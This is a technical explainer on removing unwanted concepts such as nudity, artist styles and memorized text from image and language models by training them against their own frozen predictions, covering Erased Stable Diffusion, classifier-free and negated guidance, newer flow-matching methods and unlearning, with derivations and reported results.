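# Training a model against its own frozen predictions to remove unwanted behavior without new data

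## What it means to train a model against its own predictions

Generative models sometimes produce unwanted images and text, such as imitations of a living painter's style, nudity, or private details memorized during training. Retraining a model from scratch on filtered data takes a lot of computation and can still leave much of the unwanted output. Training version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on filtered images took 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) counted 417 images with exposed body parts among its outputs for 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Another approach uses less computation. It fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it briefly for a narrow purpose, and uses a copy of the same model to produce the training targets. Training a model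 to match the predictions of a copy of itself is called self-distillation.

Gandikota and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion against its own predictions to stop it from imitating Vincent van Gogh. They supplied only his name, with no paintings by him and no replacement paintings by other people. Their procedure, Erased Stable Diffusion, uses two copies of the model: a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and a student, whose weights are updated. At each training step, the student partly generates an image for the prompt "Van Gogh", stopping while the image is still very noisy. The frozen model then makes two predictions from this image, one with the name and one with no prompt. The difference between them estimates what the name contributes. Subtracting this difference from the no-prompt prediction gives the target, which the student is trained to predict when given the name. After 1,000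 steps, each using one image, prompts containing the name still produce pictures of the right subject, but no longer in van Gogh's style.

A name is enough here only because the original training already linked it to a style. If the frozen model's predictions are the same with the name as with no prompt, the procedure has nothing to subtract.

Every method of this kind involves three choices: how to compute the target, on which inputs to match it, and which weights may change.

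*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a general recipe for the target, in which the student's prediction for the unwanted prompt should equal the frozen model's prediction for some other prompt. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) fits this recipe closely when it trains a model to treat "Grumpy Cat" as "cat". The Van Gogh case fits less well, because its target combines two frozen predictions and there may be no prompt that would produce the result. The target also doesn't always come from a strictly frozen model. Kumari and colleagues take the "cat" prediction from the student itself, to avoid holding two large networks in memory, and assume that this prediction hardly changes during training. The optimizer treats the target as a constant at each step, but the target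 can shift between steps, so an error in the student can carry over into later targets.

The loss constrains the student only on the inputs for which it is computed, so the choice of inputs matters. The choice of which weights to train determines how far the change spreads. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the image network through its cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only those layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared mainly from images whose prompts named him. Training the other layers instead also removed traces of his style from images in other artists' styles. This broader effect is unwanted when the aim is to remove one painter's style, but useful for removing nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

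### Noise predictions and logits

So far "prediction" has stood for two rather different things. A diffusion model makes images by removing noise in many small steps. Its original training takes a real image x, mixes in random noise ε, and adjusts the network until it can estimate that noise from the mixture z:

z = a·x + σ·ε

Here σ sets how much noise goes in and a sets how much of the image survives. The estimate has a second meaning, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state as

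ε(z) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability density of noisy images at that noise level. The gradient ∇ log p(z), also called the score, is the direction in which a small change to z raises its log-probability fastest. The predicted noise therefore points away from likely images, and removing some of it moves z toward them. With a prompt c, the prediction ε(z, c) does the same for log p(z | c), the log-probability of the image given the prompt. With an empty prompt the network gives the unconditional prediction, which is available because training blanks out the prompt at random for a share of the examples. The correspondence is approximate. Nothing in the design of a neural network forces its output to be the gradient of any function.

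A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token i it outputs a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the first logit by 1 changes these to about 42, 42 and 16 percent. The second and third tokens split the probability that the first one lost, and the ratio between them stays the same.

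Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant shared by all tokens, and noise predictions are scaled gradients of log-probabilities. Subtracting one log-probability from another is equivalent to dividing one probability by the other. This is why image and text methods use much the same arithmetic.

### Classifier-free guidance

The Van Gogh target reuses a formula that image generators already rely on to follow their prompts. Classifier-free guidance replaces the prompted prediction, during sampling, with

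ε̃(z, c) = ε(z) + α [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

At α = 0 the prompt has no effect and at α = 1 the prediction is the ordinary prompted one. Above 1 the formula exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z), with w = α − 1.)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(z | c) / p(z) is proportional to p(c | z), the probability that prompt c belongs to image z. If both predictions were exact, the bracket would equal −σ ∇ log p(c | z), a scaled classifier gradient obtained without training a classifier. Guidance would then weight images in proportion to p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w, making images that clearly fit the prompt more likely and borderline ones less likely, which reduces variety.

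Reversing the sign of α gives negated guidance, which steers generation away from what the prompt names. The target in Erased Stable Diffusion is this formula with α = −η, where η is the erasure strength. How well this works depends largely on whether the difference between two predictions isolates the concept. The case for using this difference is mostly empirical. Ho and Salimans caution that turning a generative model into a classifier by Bayes' rule may not yield a good classifier, and that the difference between two network outputs is not in general the gradient of any classifier.

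### The same arithmetic at sampling time

Researchers were subtracting concepts before anyone trained a model on the result. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, worked with models that assign each image an energy E, with probability proportional to exp(−E). Adding two energies multiplies the probabilities, which acts as a logical "and". For "c₂ and not c₁" they divided:

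p(x | not c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₂) / p(x | c₁)^α

In a test on simple rendered scenes, a model that controlled only an object's position produced the specified color 20 percent of the time. Adding "not that color" cut this to under 10 percent, but also lowered position accuracy from 98 to 87 percent. Each negation had to be paired with a positive concept, because negation alone does not define a proper probability distribution and in practice gave chaotic textures. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) extended the scheme to diffusion models, where using a single positive concept reduces to classifier-free guidance. It also repeated the warning about negation, since the opposite of "dark" might be "bright" or random noise.

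For text, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compared next-word probabilities under two prompts: the ordinary input, and the same input preceded by a sentence announcing that the text contains, say, a threat. Their method reduces the weight of words that become more likely under the announcement. Let Δ be a word's ordinary probability minus its probability under the announcement. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the ordinary probability by exp(λΔ); otherwise it leaves the probability alone. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. For example, a word at 10 percent ordinarily and 30 percent under the announcement has Δ = −0.2, so at λ = 10 its weight drops to about 1.4 percent before rescaling.

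The method encourages bad text in order to avoid it because language models of the time handled negation poorly, and a text that opens by declaring itself "not racist" is probably about something close to racism. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, the method at λ = 10 lowered the average rate of six undesirable attributes, as measured by an automatic classifier, from 39.4 to 28.8 percent in the output of GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 17.5 to 17.6. At λ = 100 the rate fell to 17.6 percent and perplexity rose to 21.4. In a smaller sample, human raters found each attribute about half as often as the classifier did, but they also saw a reduction of about half at λ = 100.

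Correcting the model's prediction does not change its weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave the correction out. Fine-tuning the model toward the corrected prediction is meant to prevent this.

### Matching losses

Training needs a number that shrinks as the student approaches its target. For noise predictions this is usually the squared error, ‖student − target‖², the sum of squared differences over all components. For next-token probabilities it is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

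KL(p ‖ q) = sum over i of p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

which is zero only when p and q agree. The order of the arguments matters. With the target as p, the loss is large when the student gives little probability to something the target makes likely. With the student as p, it is large when the student gives probability to something the target makes unlikely. Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, chose the second order for removing memorized text because it penalizes leftover confidence in the old answer, and they accept some loss of variety in exchange.

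Many papers report cross-entropy instead of KL divergence. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the choice doesn't matter when the target is fixed, because the two then differ only by a constant. The image and text losses are also closely related. Kumari and colleagues start from the KL divergence between two whole denoising processes and derive a weighted distance between noise predictions. This works because each denoising step draws from a bell curve, and the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width depends only on how far apart their centers are.

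### How much data "without new data" allows

"Without new data" can mean different things. In the strictest sense, a person supplies only the name of a concept, as in the Van Gogh case. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) also starts from names, up to 20 at once, and generates all its training images with a model whose weights are a running average of the student's.

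Other methods need prompts. To remove "Grumpy Cat" from an image model, Kumari and colleagues had a second model, ChatGPT, write 200 prompts about cats, from which the image model made 1,000 training images. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) needs pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain question and the same question with an irrelevant cue added, such as the user's mistaken opinion. The model's own response to the plain question is the training target for the version with the cue.

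Methods that remove memorized passages or facts generally need forget text, meaning examples of what should go. Dong and colleagues use forget text but no retain text, meaning examples of what should stay. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat forget text as dispreferred answers and measure the student against a frozen reference model; retain text is optional, though it improves their results. Vasilev and colleagues test their method with and without retain text. The model has usually seen the forget text in training, but people who want it removed may well be unable to obtain it. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reveal and Release* that such text is often private, rare or legally restricted.

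One method has the model write the forget text itself. To remove toxic language, researchers searched for instructions that led the model to produce toxic and varied continuations, and collected 89,497 of these continuations. On the hardest prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.73 to 0.30, compared with 0.45 for an older method trained on outside text. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of self-written text, because the new method also trained on retain text between subtractions, while the older one made a single subtraction. The new method also needed existing prompts to continue and an automatic toxicity score to guide the search.

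*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the removal method constant and changes only the author of the forget text. Textbook-style passages by the language model Mistral worked at least as well as those by the stronger GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3 did worse with its own passages on biosecurity. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports the strongest forgetting with self-generated text, provided that the sampling is varied but not noisy.

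*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which relies on outside text more than the other methods here. ELM computes its targets from the original model's own predictions, but on outside text for both the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain. The forget text alone consisted of 5,000 passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity.

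| Method | Supplied from outside | Supplied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion, Gandikota and colleagues | A concept name | Images, targets |
| Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, Kim and colleagues | Concept names | Images, targets |
| Concept ablation, Kumari and colleagues | Prompts, a replacement concept | Images, targets |
| Consistency training, Irpan and colleagues | Paired prompts | Answers or internal activations |
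| UNDIAL, Dong and colleagues | Forget text | Targets |
| Negative Preference Optimization, Zhang and colleagues | Forget text; retain text optional | Reference probabilities |
| Unilogit, Vasilev and colleagues | Forget text; retain text where available | Targets |
| Reveal and Release, Xie and colleagues | Prompts, retain text, a relevance score | Forget text |
| ELM, Gandikota and colleagues | Forget text and retain text | Targets |

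Collecting retain text takes effort, but developers do it because removal can go wrong. Drift is a change in behavior that nobody meant to remove, such as when removing one painter's style weakens another's. Collapse is the loss of coherent or varied output during training, such as when a language model starts to produce gibberish. Incomplete removal means the unwanted behavior disappears on ordinary prompts but returns under other inputs or after further training.

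## Subtracting a concept from an image model's predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that removed van Gogh's style, begins with a formula for how likely each image should be after the edit. Gandikota and colleagues want an image x to become rarer the better it fits the unwanted concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the frozen model's distribution over images, P(c | x) is the probability that c describes the image, and η is the erasure strength. If two images are equally likely before the edit, but P(c | x) is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the formula makes the first nine times less likely than the second at η = 1 and 729 times less likely at η = 3.

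### From the formula to a target

A diffusion model has no built-in classifier to supply P(c | x). As in classifier-free guidance, Bayes' rule gets around this:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η [log P(x | c) + log P(c) − log P(x)] + constant

The next step is the gradient with respect to the image. Neither log P(c) nor the constant depends on x, so both vanish:

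∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η [∇ log P(x | c) − ∇ log P(x)]

Multiplying through by −σ turns these gradients into noise predictions. For a partly noisy image z, the result is the target:

target = ε(z) − η [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one component of the image without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The concept then accounts for the difference of 0.3, so the target is 0.2 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1 at η = 1 and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 at η = 3.

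The derivation describes a single distribution over images that does not depend on a prompt, but ESD trains the student to make this prediction only when the prompt is c.

To check the bracketed term, Gandikota and colleagues amplified the difference between the two predictions tenfold for several prompts and decoded each result into a picture. The pictures showed recognizable patterns of the style or object in the prompt. This visual check covers only a handful of examples, but it suggests that the difference captures much of the intended concept.

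### One training step

Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. ESD works entirely on latents. As in the van Gogh example, the student partly denoises a latent z for the prompt c, and the frozen model's two predictions for z give the target. The student then predicts the noise in z with the prompt c, and the optimizer updates the student's weights to reduce ‖student's prediction − target‖².

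Gandikota and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-5 for the 1,000 steps. Much of the computation goes into producing z. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls the procedure inefficient because every update needs a fresh partial run of the sampler. The advantage of these fresh runs is that the student trains on the kind of latent it currently produces for the unwanted prompt.

ESD can also erase a single artwork, but this version needs a picture from outside the model, because it replaces the generated latent with a noised copy of a real picture. Gandikota and colleagues removed *The Starry Night* this way with little effect on van Gogh's broader style. When they erased several paintings at once, other artworks that the model had memorized also began to change, though images that weren't art hardly did.

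### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar generated pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car's features only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to each other, contributed in both cases.

This helps explain why the choice of layers to train determines how broadly the concept is erased. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network.

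On the sexual-content prompts of a public benchmark, automatic classifiers flagged 35 percent of the original model's images as inappropriate. Erasing nudity at η = 3 reduced this to 23 percent with ESD-x and 12 percent with ESD-u.

ESD-x also partly suppresses a concept when the prompt words it differently from the training text. Gandikota and colleagues trained it on five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that avoid its name, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then generated 100 images from prompts that did use the name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of them, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

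### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

These experiments date from 2023 and used a model that is now old, but they are still the most complete account of what the subtraction does.

**Nudity.** Over 4,703 prompts, ESD-u at η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Gandikota and colleagues also generated images for 30,000 ordinary captions and computed the FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, possibly because the real photographs contain no nudity. At η = 3 it worsened to 17.27.

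**Artistic style.** Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image came from the same artist. The study covered five artists or series whose styles people had reportedly imitated with Stable Diffusion.

| Source of the extra image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same artist | 3.85 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
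| A human artist with a similar style | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Stable Diffusion after ESD-x | 1.12 |

In this study, training the subtraction into the weights worked much better than using a negative prompt, which steers away from the artist's name during sampling. The erased images also scored far below the work of similar human artists, which suggests that ESD-x removed more than one artist's style. Participants gave imitations of artists whose styles should have survived an average rating of 2.92, slightly below the unedited model's 3.21, but with 13 raters the uncertainty ranges overlap.

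The hardest test was erasing objects, using ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, generated 500 images per class from each model and had an image classifier label them. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on the erased class and from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on the other nine.

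Results varied widely between classes. Erasing "French horn" took that class from 99.6 to 0.4 percent, but also took the other classes from 75.8 to 49.4. Erasing "church" did the least damage to other classes, but church itself only dropped from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, because the edited model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings. Similarly, parachutes lost their ribs. It seems the difference between the two predictions can capture an object's most distinctive details and miss the object itself. More successful removal did not always mean more damage, since erasing "golf ball" took that class from 97.4 to 5.8 percent and lowered the others by about ten points.

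Raising the erasure strength η removes more of the concept but also worsens the side effects. The table shows results for ESD-u models with nudity erased, tested on 1,000 images for each of the ten object classes.

| η | Nudity removed | Object accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 roughly halves the remaining nudity but makes the damage to unrelated objects about five times worse, partly because a large η puts the target far from anything the model would ordinarily predict.

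### Naming a replacement

The ESD formula specifies what to move away from and leaves open what should appear instead. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, put a replacement prompt m where ESD has the empty one:

target = ε(z, m) − γ [ε(z, c) − ε(z, m)]

Here γ has the same role as η. The replacement was "a person wearing clothes" for nudity and unrelated scenery for everyday objects, such as "forest" for a cat.

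They trained the student as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. Switching the adapter off gives back the original model, and UnGuide makes use of this during sampling by mixing the two:

w · original + (1 − w) · adapted

UnGuide chooses the weight w based on the prompt. It partly denoises a few images, measures how far the two models' predictions differ, and compares this with their difference on an empty prompt. A larger difference suggests that the prompt involves the erased concept, so UnGuide sets w = −1, which gives twice the adapted prediction minus the original one. This is negated guidance again, steering away from the original model's prediction. If the difference is smaller, UnGuide sets w to 1 or more, which favors the original model.

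Polowczyk and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one of ten common classes (such as airplane, cat and truck) at a time. They also ran both versions of ESD.

| Method | Erased class still recognized | Synonyms still recognized | Other classes recognized | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 743 |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% | 315 |
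| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% | 123 |
| UnGuide | 6.5% | 7.7% | 98.7% | 31 |

The ESD rows, which come from another group's tests, confirm that training the cross-attention layers spares other classes and that training the remaining layers removes more of the target class. UnGuide looks better than either, but much of its preservation score comes from sending harmless prompts back to the original model. At w = 1, its output is exactly the original model's. UnGuide also has to keep the original weights, so anyone who has a copy can switch the adapter off. Training the subtraction into the weights was supposed to remove this weakness.

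### From noise to velocity

Newer image models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching. Training mixes an image x with noise ε along a straight line, z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε. The network learns to predict the velocity x − ε, which points from the noise to the image. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1.

ESD's arithmetic carries over without loss. Rearranging the mixing formula gives x − ε = (z − ε)/t, so a velocity prediction amounts to a noise prediction in another form: v(z) = [z − ε(z)]/t. Inserting this into the subtracted velocity gives

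v(z) − η [v(z, c) − v(z)] = [z − target]/t

where "target" is the noise target from before. The squared error in velocity equals the squared error in noise divided by t², so the noisiest latents count for more. Otherwise the two losses ask for the same thing.

The choice of whether to train the cross-attention layers doesn't apply to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers. FLUX is a transformer that processes image patches and text tokens through joint attention, as *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) describes. Kim and Qi had already noted that methods built around one image network need changes or a redesign to work on another.

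To run ESD on FLUX.1-dev, Grebe and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the weights that determine how strongly one token influences another. The adapter has about 7.5 million parameters, compared with the model's 12 billion. They kept η at 1 and raised the learning rate to 1e-3, a hundred times the original value. They used 500 updates for nudity and gore, and 100 or 200 for named people and characters. Removing nudity took about 32 minutes on one A100 GPU.

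Many newer methods also replace the empty prompt, as UnGuide does. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, write the shared target as

u_a + s (u_a − u_c)

where u_c is the frozen model's velocity for the concept and u_a its velocity for an "anchor" prompt describing what should appear instead, such as "fully dressed". At s = 0 the student simply learns to copy the anchor.

### How ESD scores on newer models

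Grebe and colleagues' results depend heavily on the concept being removed. In the table, the "related" column gives the average share of images in which a classifier still recognized similar people or characters that the model should still be able to generate.

| Concept | Test | Before | After ESD | Related, after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 931 benchmark prompts | 20.2% unsafe | 17.6% | |
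| Nudity | 100 images from plain requests | 77% | 56% | |
| Gore | Risky prompts that mention blood | 83.9% | 73.7% | |
| Gore | 100 images from plain requests | 100% | 4% | |
| Albert Einstein | 100 images | 100% | 1% | 54.7% |
| Angela Merkel | 100 images | 100% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Stitch | 100 images | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Son Goku | 100 images | 100% | 2% | 70.7% |

On FLUX, ESD reliably removes a concept that has a proper name, but often removes some related concepts too. After ESD erased Einstein, the model produced recognizable pictures of Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama only a little over half the time. ESD barely affects nudity, which can appear in many ways and without any particular word in the prompt. Its effect on gore is in between, since plain requests almost never produce gore afterward but longer prompts mostly still do.

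*FlowErase-RL* (2026) evaluated ESD on FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of the model, with much the same tests as the 2023 paper, so the results for the old and new models can be roughly compared.

| What remained after ESD, as a share of the original | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity on the 4,703 prompts | 17% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the erased object | 16% | 55% |
| Accuracy on the other objects | 81% | 55% |

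The nudity row compares counts of images with counts of detected body parts (602 before, 419 after), so only the size of the gap is informative. The object rows are more worrying because, on FLUX, ESD damaged the objects it should have kept as much as the one it should have removed. Style was the exception, since a classifier recognized van Gogh in only 4 percent of the images after erasure.

All of these scores come from people proposing a competing method, and ESD has no official settings for FLUX. Training other layers or using more updates might improve ESD's results.

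### Is the subtraction at fault, or the training?

*Differential Vector Erasure* uses the same kind of difference without training anything. During sampling, it corrects the model's velocity using the difference between the velocities for the concept and for an anchor prompt. In the *FlowErase-RL* tests, this left 201 of the 602 nudity detections, compared with 419 for ESD. So the difference still captures much of the concept in a flow-matching model, and some of ESD's shortfall probably comes from how the student learns it. But the correction also harms other classes. In the object tests, it left only 4 percent of the accuracy on the erased class and just 19 percent of the accuracy on the others.

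GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues propose, changes the training. Its loss is

max(0, distance to anchor − η · distance to concept)

where both distances run from the student's prediction to a prediction by the frozen model, and η here weighs the push against the pull. At η = 1, the setting for nudity, the loss reaches zero once the student's prediction is at least as close to the anchor as to the concept. ESD asks for a bigger move, to a point beyond the unconditional prediction, and yet GEM removes more. Unsafe images on the 931 nudity prompts fell to 6.8 percent, in under four minutes of training. GEM also trains only on the early, noisiest part of generation, and takes several latents from each run of the sampler. I would guess that this matters more than how far the target lies from the concept, but the comparison changes several things at once, so it can't settle the question.

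GEM removed more than ESD but also changed ordinary images about twice as much, with an FID against the original model's own images of 8.2 compared with 4.1. For named people, however, GEM affected related concepts less than ESD did. After GEM erased Einstein, the classifier still recognized the related people 83 percent of the time.

Leghettas and Püschel keep most of GEM's procedure and use a subtracted target again, but replace the squared error. Squared error penalizes mistakes equally in every direction, although only movement along the line between concept and anchor removes anything. Their method learns how heavily to penalize errors along that line and across it. An outer training loop adjusts these penalties according to how well the resulting student erases the concept and how little its predictions change on the anchor prompt.

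On prompts that mention blood, this cut the share of unsafe images to 14.4 percent, from 53.9 percent with GEM. It did slightly worse than GEM on one of six nudity tests, and removing nudity took 211 minutes of training instead of 4. It also removed Einstein completely, but the share of Mandela pictures that were recognizable fell from 81 to 21 percent. Leghettas and Püschel suggest this happened because the two men share facial features and the outer loop never checked any prompt about Mandela.

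*FlowErase-RL* trains with rewards instead of frozen predictions. It generates images, scores them with a nudity detector and with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text, and reinforces the better ones. It also uses a retain set of unrelated prompts and images. On FLUX.1 schnell, only 53 nudity detections remained, and the model kept 98 percent of its accuracy on other objects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method cut detections from 743 to 29 but badly hurt image quality, raising FID from 34.9 to 56.4. The proposed explanation is that a smaller model is easier both to erase from and to damage, which may also partly explain why ESD's removal is weaker on FLUX.

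ESD is even weaker when it erases many concepts at once. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used it on twelve concepts together, and 482 of the 602 nudity detections remained. The paper's alternative first trains twelve models with *FlowErase-RL*, one per concept. A single student then learns to match each model on the concept it was trained to erase, and to match the original model on ordinary captions. As in ESD, the student generates its own training latents. The student left 66 detections, but the twelve models were trained using outside detectors and scores, which ESD doesn't need.

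## What distribution a subtracted target describes

ESD's target comes from a formula for a new distribution over images, P(x) / P(c | x)^η. The formula defines a distribution only if its values add up to a finite total over all possible images, because they must be divided by that total to give probabilities that sum to one. Dividing by P(c | x) could make the total infinite, since P(c | x) can be arbitrarily close to zero. At η = 1, the formula multiplies an image's weight by a million if the image has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the concept, and by a billion if the chance is one in a billion, even though a user would see both images as lacking the concept.

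### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single number. Images in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s², and images of the concept follow one with mean m and variance v. By Bayes' rule, the formula is proportional to P(x)^(1+η) / P(x | c)^η. Multiplying and dividing bell curves adds and subtracts their precisions (a precision is one divided by a variance), so the result has

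precision = (1 + η)/s² − η/v

mean = −(η m/v) / precision

This is a distribution only if the precision is positive, which requires v > ηs²/(1 + η). This means the concept's images must not be too similar.

If s² = 1, m = 1 and η = 1, the target distribution exists only when v exceeds 0.5. At v = 0.6 it has mean −5 and variance 3, though only about three in ten million of the original images lie at −5 or below. At v = 0.25 the precision is −2 and there is no distribution, because the weight is lowest at x = 2 and grows without limit in both directions. By comparison, if a fifth of all images showed the concept, deleting them would only move the mean from 0 to −0.25 for either value of v.

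These numbers are an illustration, not measurements of a real model. Real images have thousands of dimensions and don't follow bell curves. But more dimensions don't make the condition easier to meet, because a bell curve in many dimensions needs positive precision in every direction. The formula fails if the concept restricts images enough in any one of them.

A small strength avoids the problem. In ESD's formula, the unwanted concept counts η/(1 + η) times as much as the general distribution, which is 0.5 at η = 1 and 0.75 at η = 3. Du and colleagues used an exponent of 0.01 to negate concepts. In a two-dimensional test with a weight of 0.35, *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) placed 4,973 of 5,000 samples near the wanted clusters and none near the unwanted ones.

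### Why training gives no warning

The training loss compares the student's prediction with the target for one latent at a time. Two finite predictions always give a finite target, so the squared error can reach zero even if the distribution does not exist. In the example with v = 0.25, the target is a straight-line function of the latent, which is easy to learn.

The problem also doesn't arise when there is enough noise. Adding noise raises both variances by the same amount, which brings their ratio closer to one. With s² = 1 and noise mixed in so that the total variance stays at 1, the concept's variance rises from 0.25 toward 1 as the noise increases. When noise makes up more than a third of the total, the concept's variance exceeds 0.5 and the target describes a proper distribution. Generation starts at high noise, so the problem appears only in the later steps.

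The sampler produces images anyway. Its equations can be solved exactly for this example, assuming perfect predictions and no fresh noise added along the way. At v = 0.6, the samples have variance 1.7 and mean −1.4, which is much less extreme than the formula's mean of −5. At v = 0.25, they have mean −2.4 and variance 4, even though the target distribution doesn't exist. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for ordinary positive guidance, where samples from a mixture of bell curves bunch together more tightly than the reweighting formula predicts. The formula is therefore a poor guide to exactly what the model will generate.

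In the example, the difference between the two predictions grows in proportion to the distance from a point near the concept, so subtraction pushes hardest on images that have little to do with the concept. *ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with three clusters of points, only one of which contained the unwanted class. Negated guidance moved the other two clusters away from their original positions.

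Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) raise the same objections in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from low-dimensional examples because negated guidance is useful in practice. ESD also removes many concepts at η = 1 with tolerable side effects, although its damage to unrelated objects grows with η, as expected from the example.

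### Sampling guidance multiplies the erasure strength

People who use the edited model normally turn on classifier-free guidance. Write d for the concept direction, ε(z, c) − ε(z). If training succeeds and leaves the no-prompt prediction unchanged, the student predicts ε(z) − ηd for the erased prompt. Guidance at scale α then gives

ε(z) + α [(ε(z) − ηd) − ε(z)] = ε(z) − αηd

With η = 1 and α = 7.5, a common value of α for Stable Diffusion, the sampler moves 7.5 times as far from the no-prompt prediction as the training target does. In the earlier numerical example, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but the sampler uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. In the bell-curve example, an effective strength of 7.5 raises the minimum v from 0.5 to 0.88, so v = 0.6 no longer gives a distribution.

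Kim and colleagues criticize ESD on related grounds, arguing that guidance may heavily influence what the edited model generates. The size of this effect depends on the no-prompt prediction, which ESD's loss does not constrain. If that prediction also moved by −ηd, the student's two predictions would be equal and α would have no effect. ESD-u trains layers that work the same way with or without a prompt, so its no-prompt prediction probably moves by part of −ηd.

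### Subtracting several concepts at once

A single target for several concepts has to combine their directions, and Kim and colleagues warn that the directions may cancel out. If one concept raises a component of the prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, subtracting both leaves that component unchanged.

At η = 1, subtracting the directions for concepts A and B divides P(x) by both P(A | x) and P(B | x). If an image almost certainly shows A and almost certainly doesn't show B, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001, their product is 0.000099. If another image probably shows neither, with probabilities of 0.01 each, the product is 0.0001. Dividing by these products slightly favors the image of A, because its much lower probability of showing B outweighs its higher probability of showing A.

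Kim and colleagues tested this by generating 5,000 images from prompts made of a country's name and the word "body". The original model produced nudity in 74 percent of them. ESD-x at η = 3 reduced this to 14 percent when it erased one concept, but only to 47 percent when it erased 20 harmful concepts. Cancellation may explain part of the difference, but their own method, which subtracts nothing, also did worse with 20 concepts. Its nudity rate rose from 1.7 to 12.6 percent, so removing many concepts is harder even without subtraction.

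### Making the strength depend on the image

The bell-curve example suggests subtracting strongly only where the concept is likely to be present. Several methods do this during sampling.

Koulischer and colleagues replace division by P(c | x) with multiplication by the probability that the concept is absent:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) [1 − P(c | x)]

No image's weight can now increase by more than the overall rescaling, so this is always a distribution. In the bell-curve example it gives the modest shift to −0.25. Taking the gradient of the logarithm brings back the familiar subtraction, but with a variable strength:

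ε(z) − λ · P(c | z) / [1 − P(c | z)] · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

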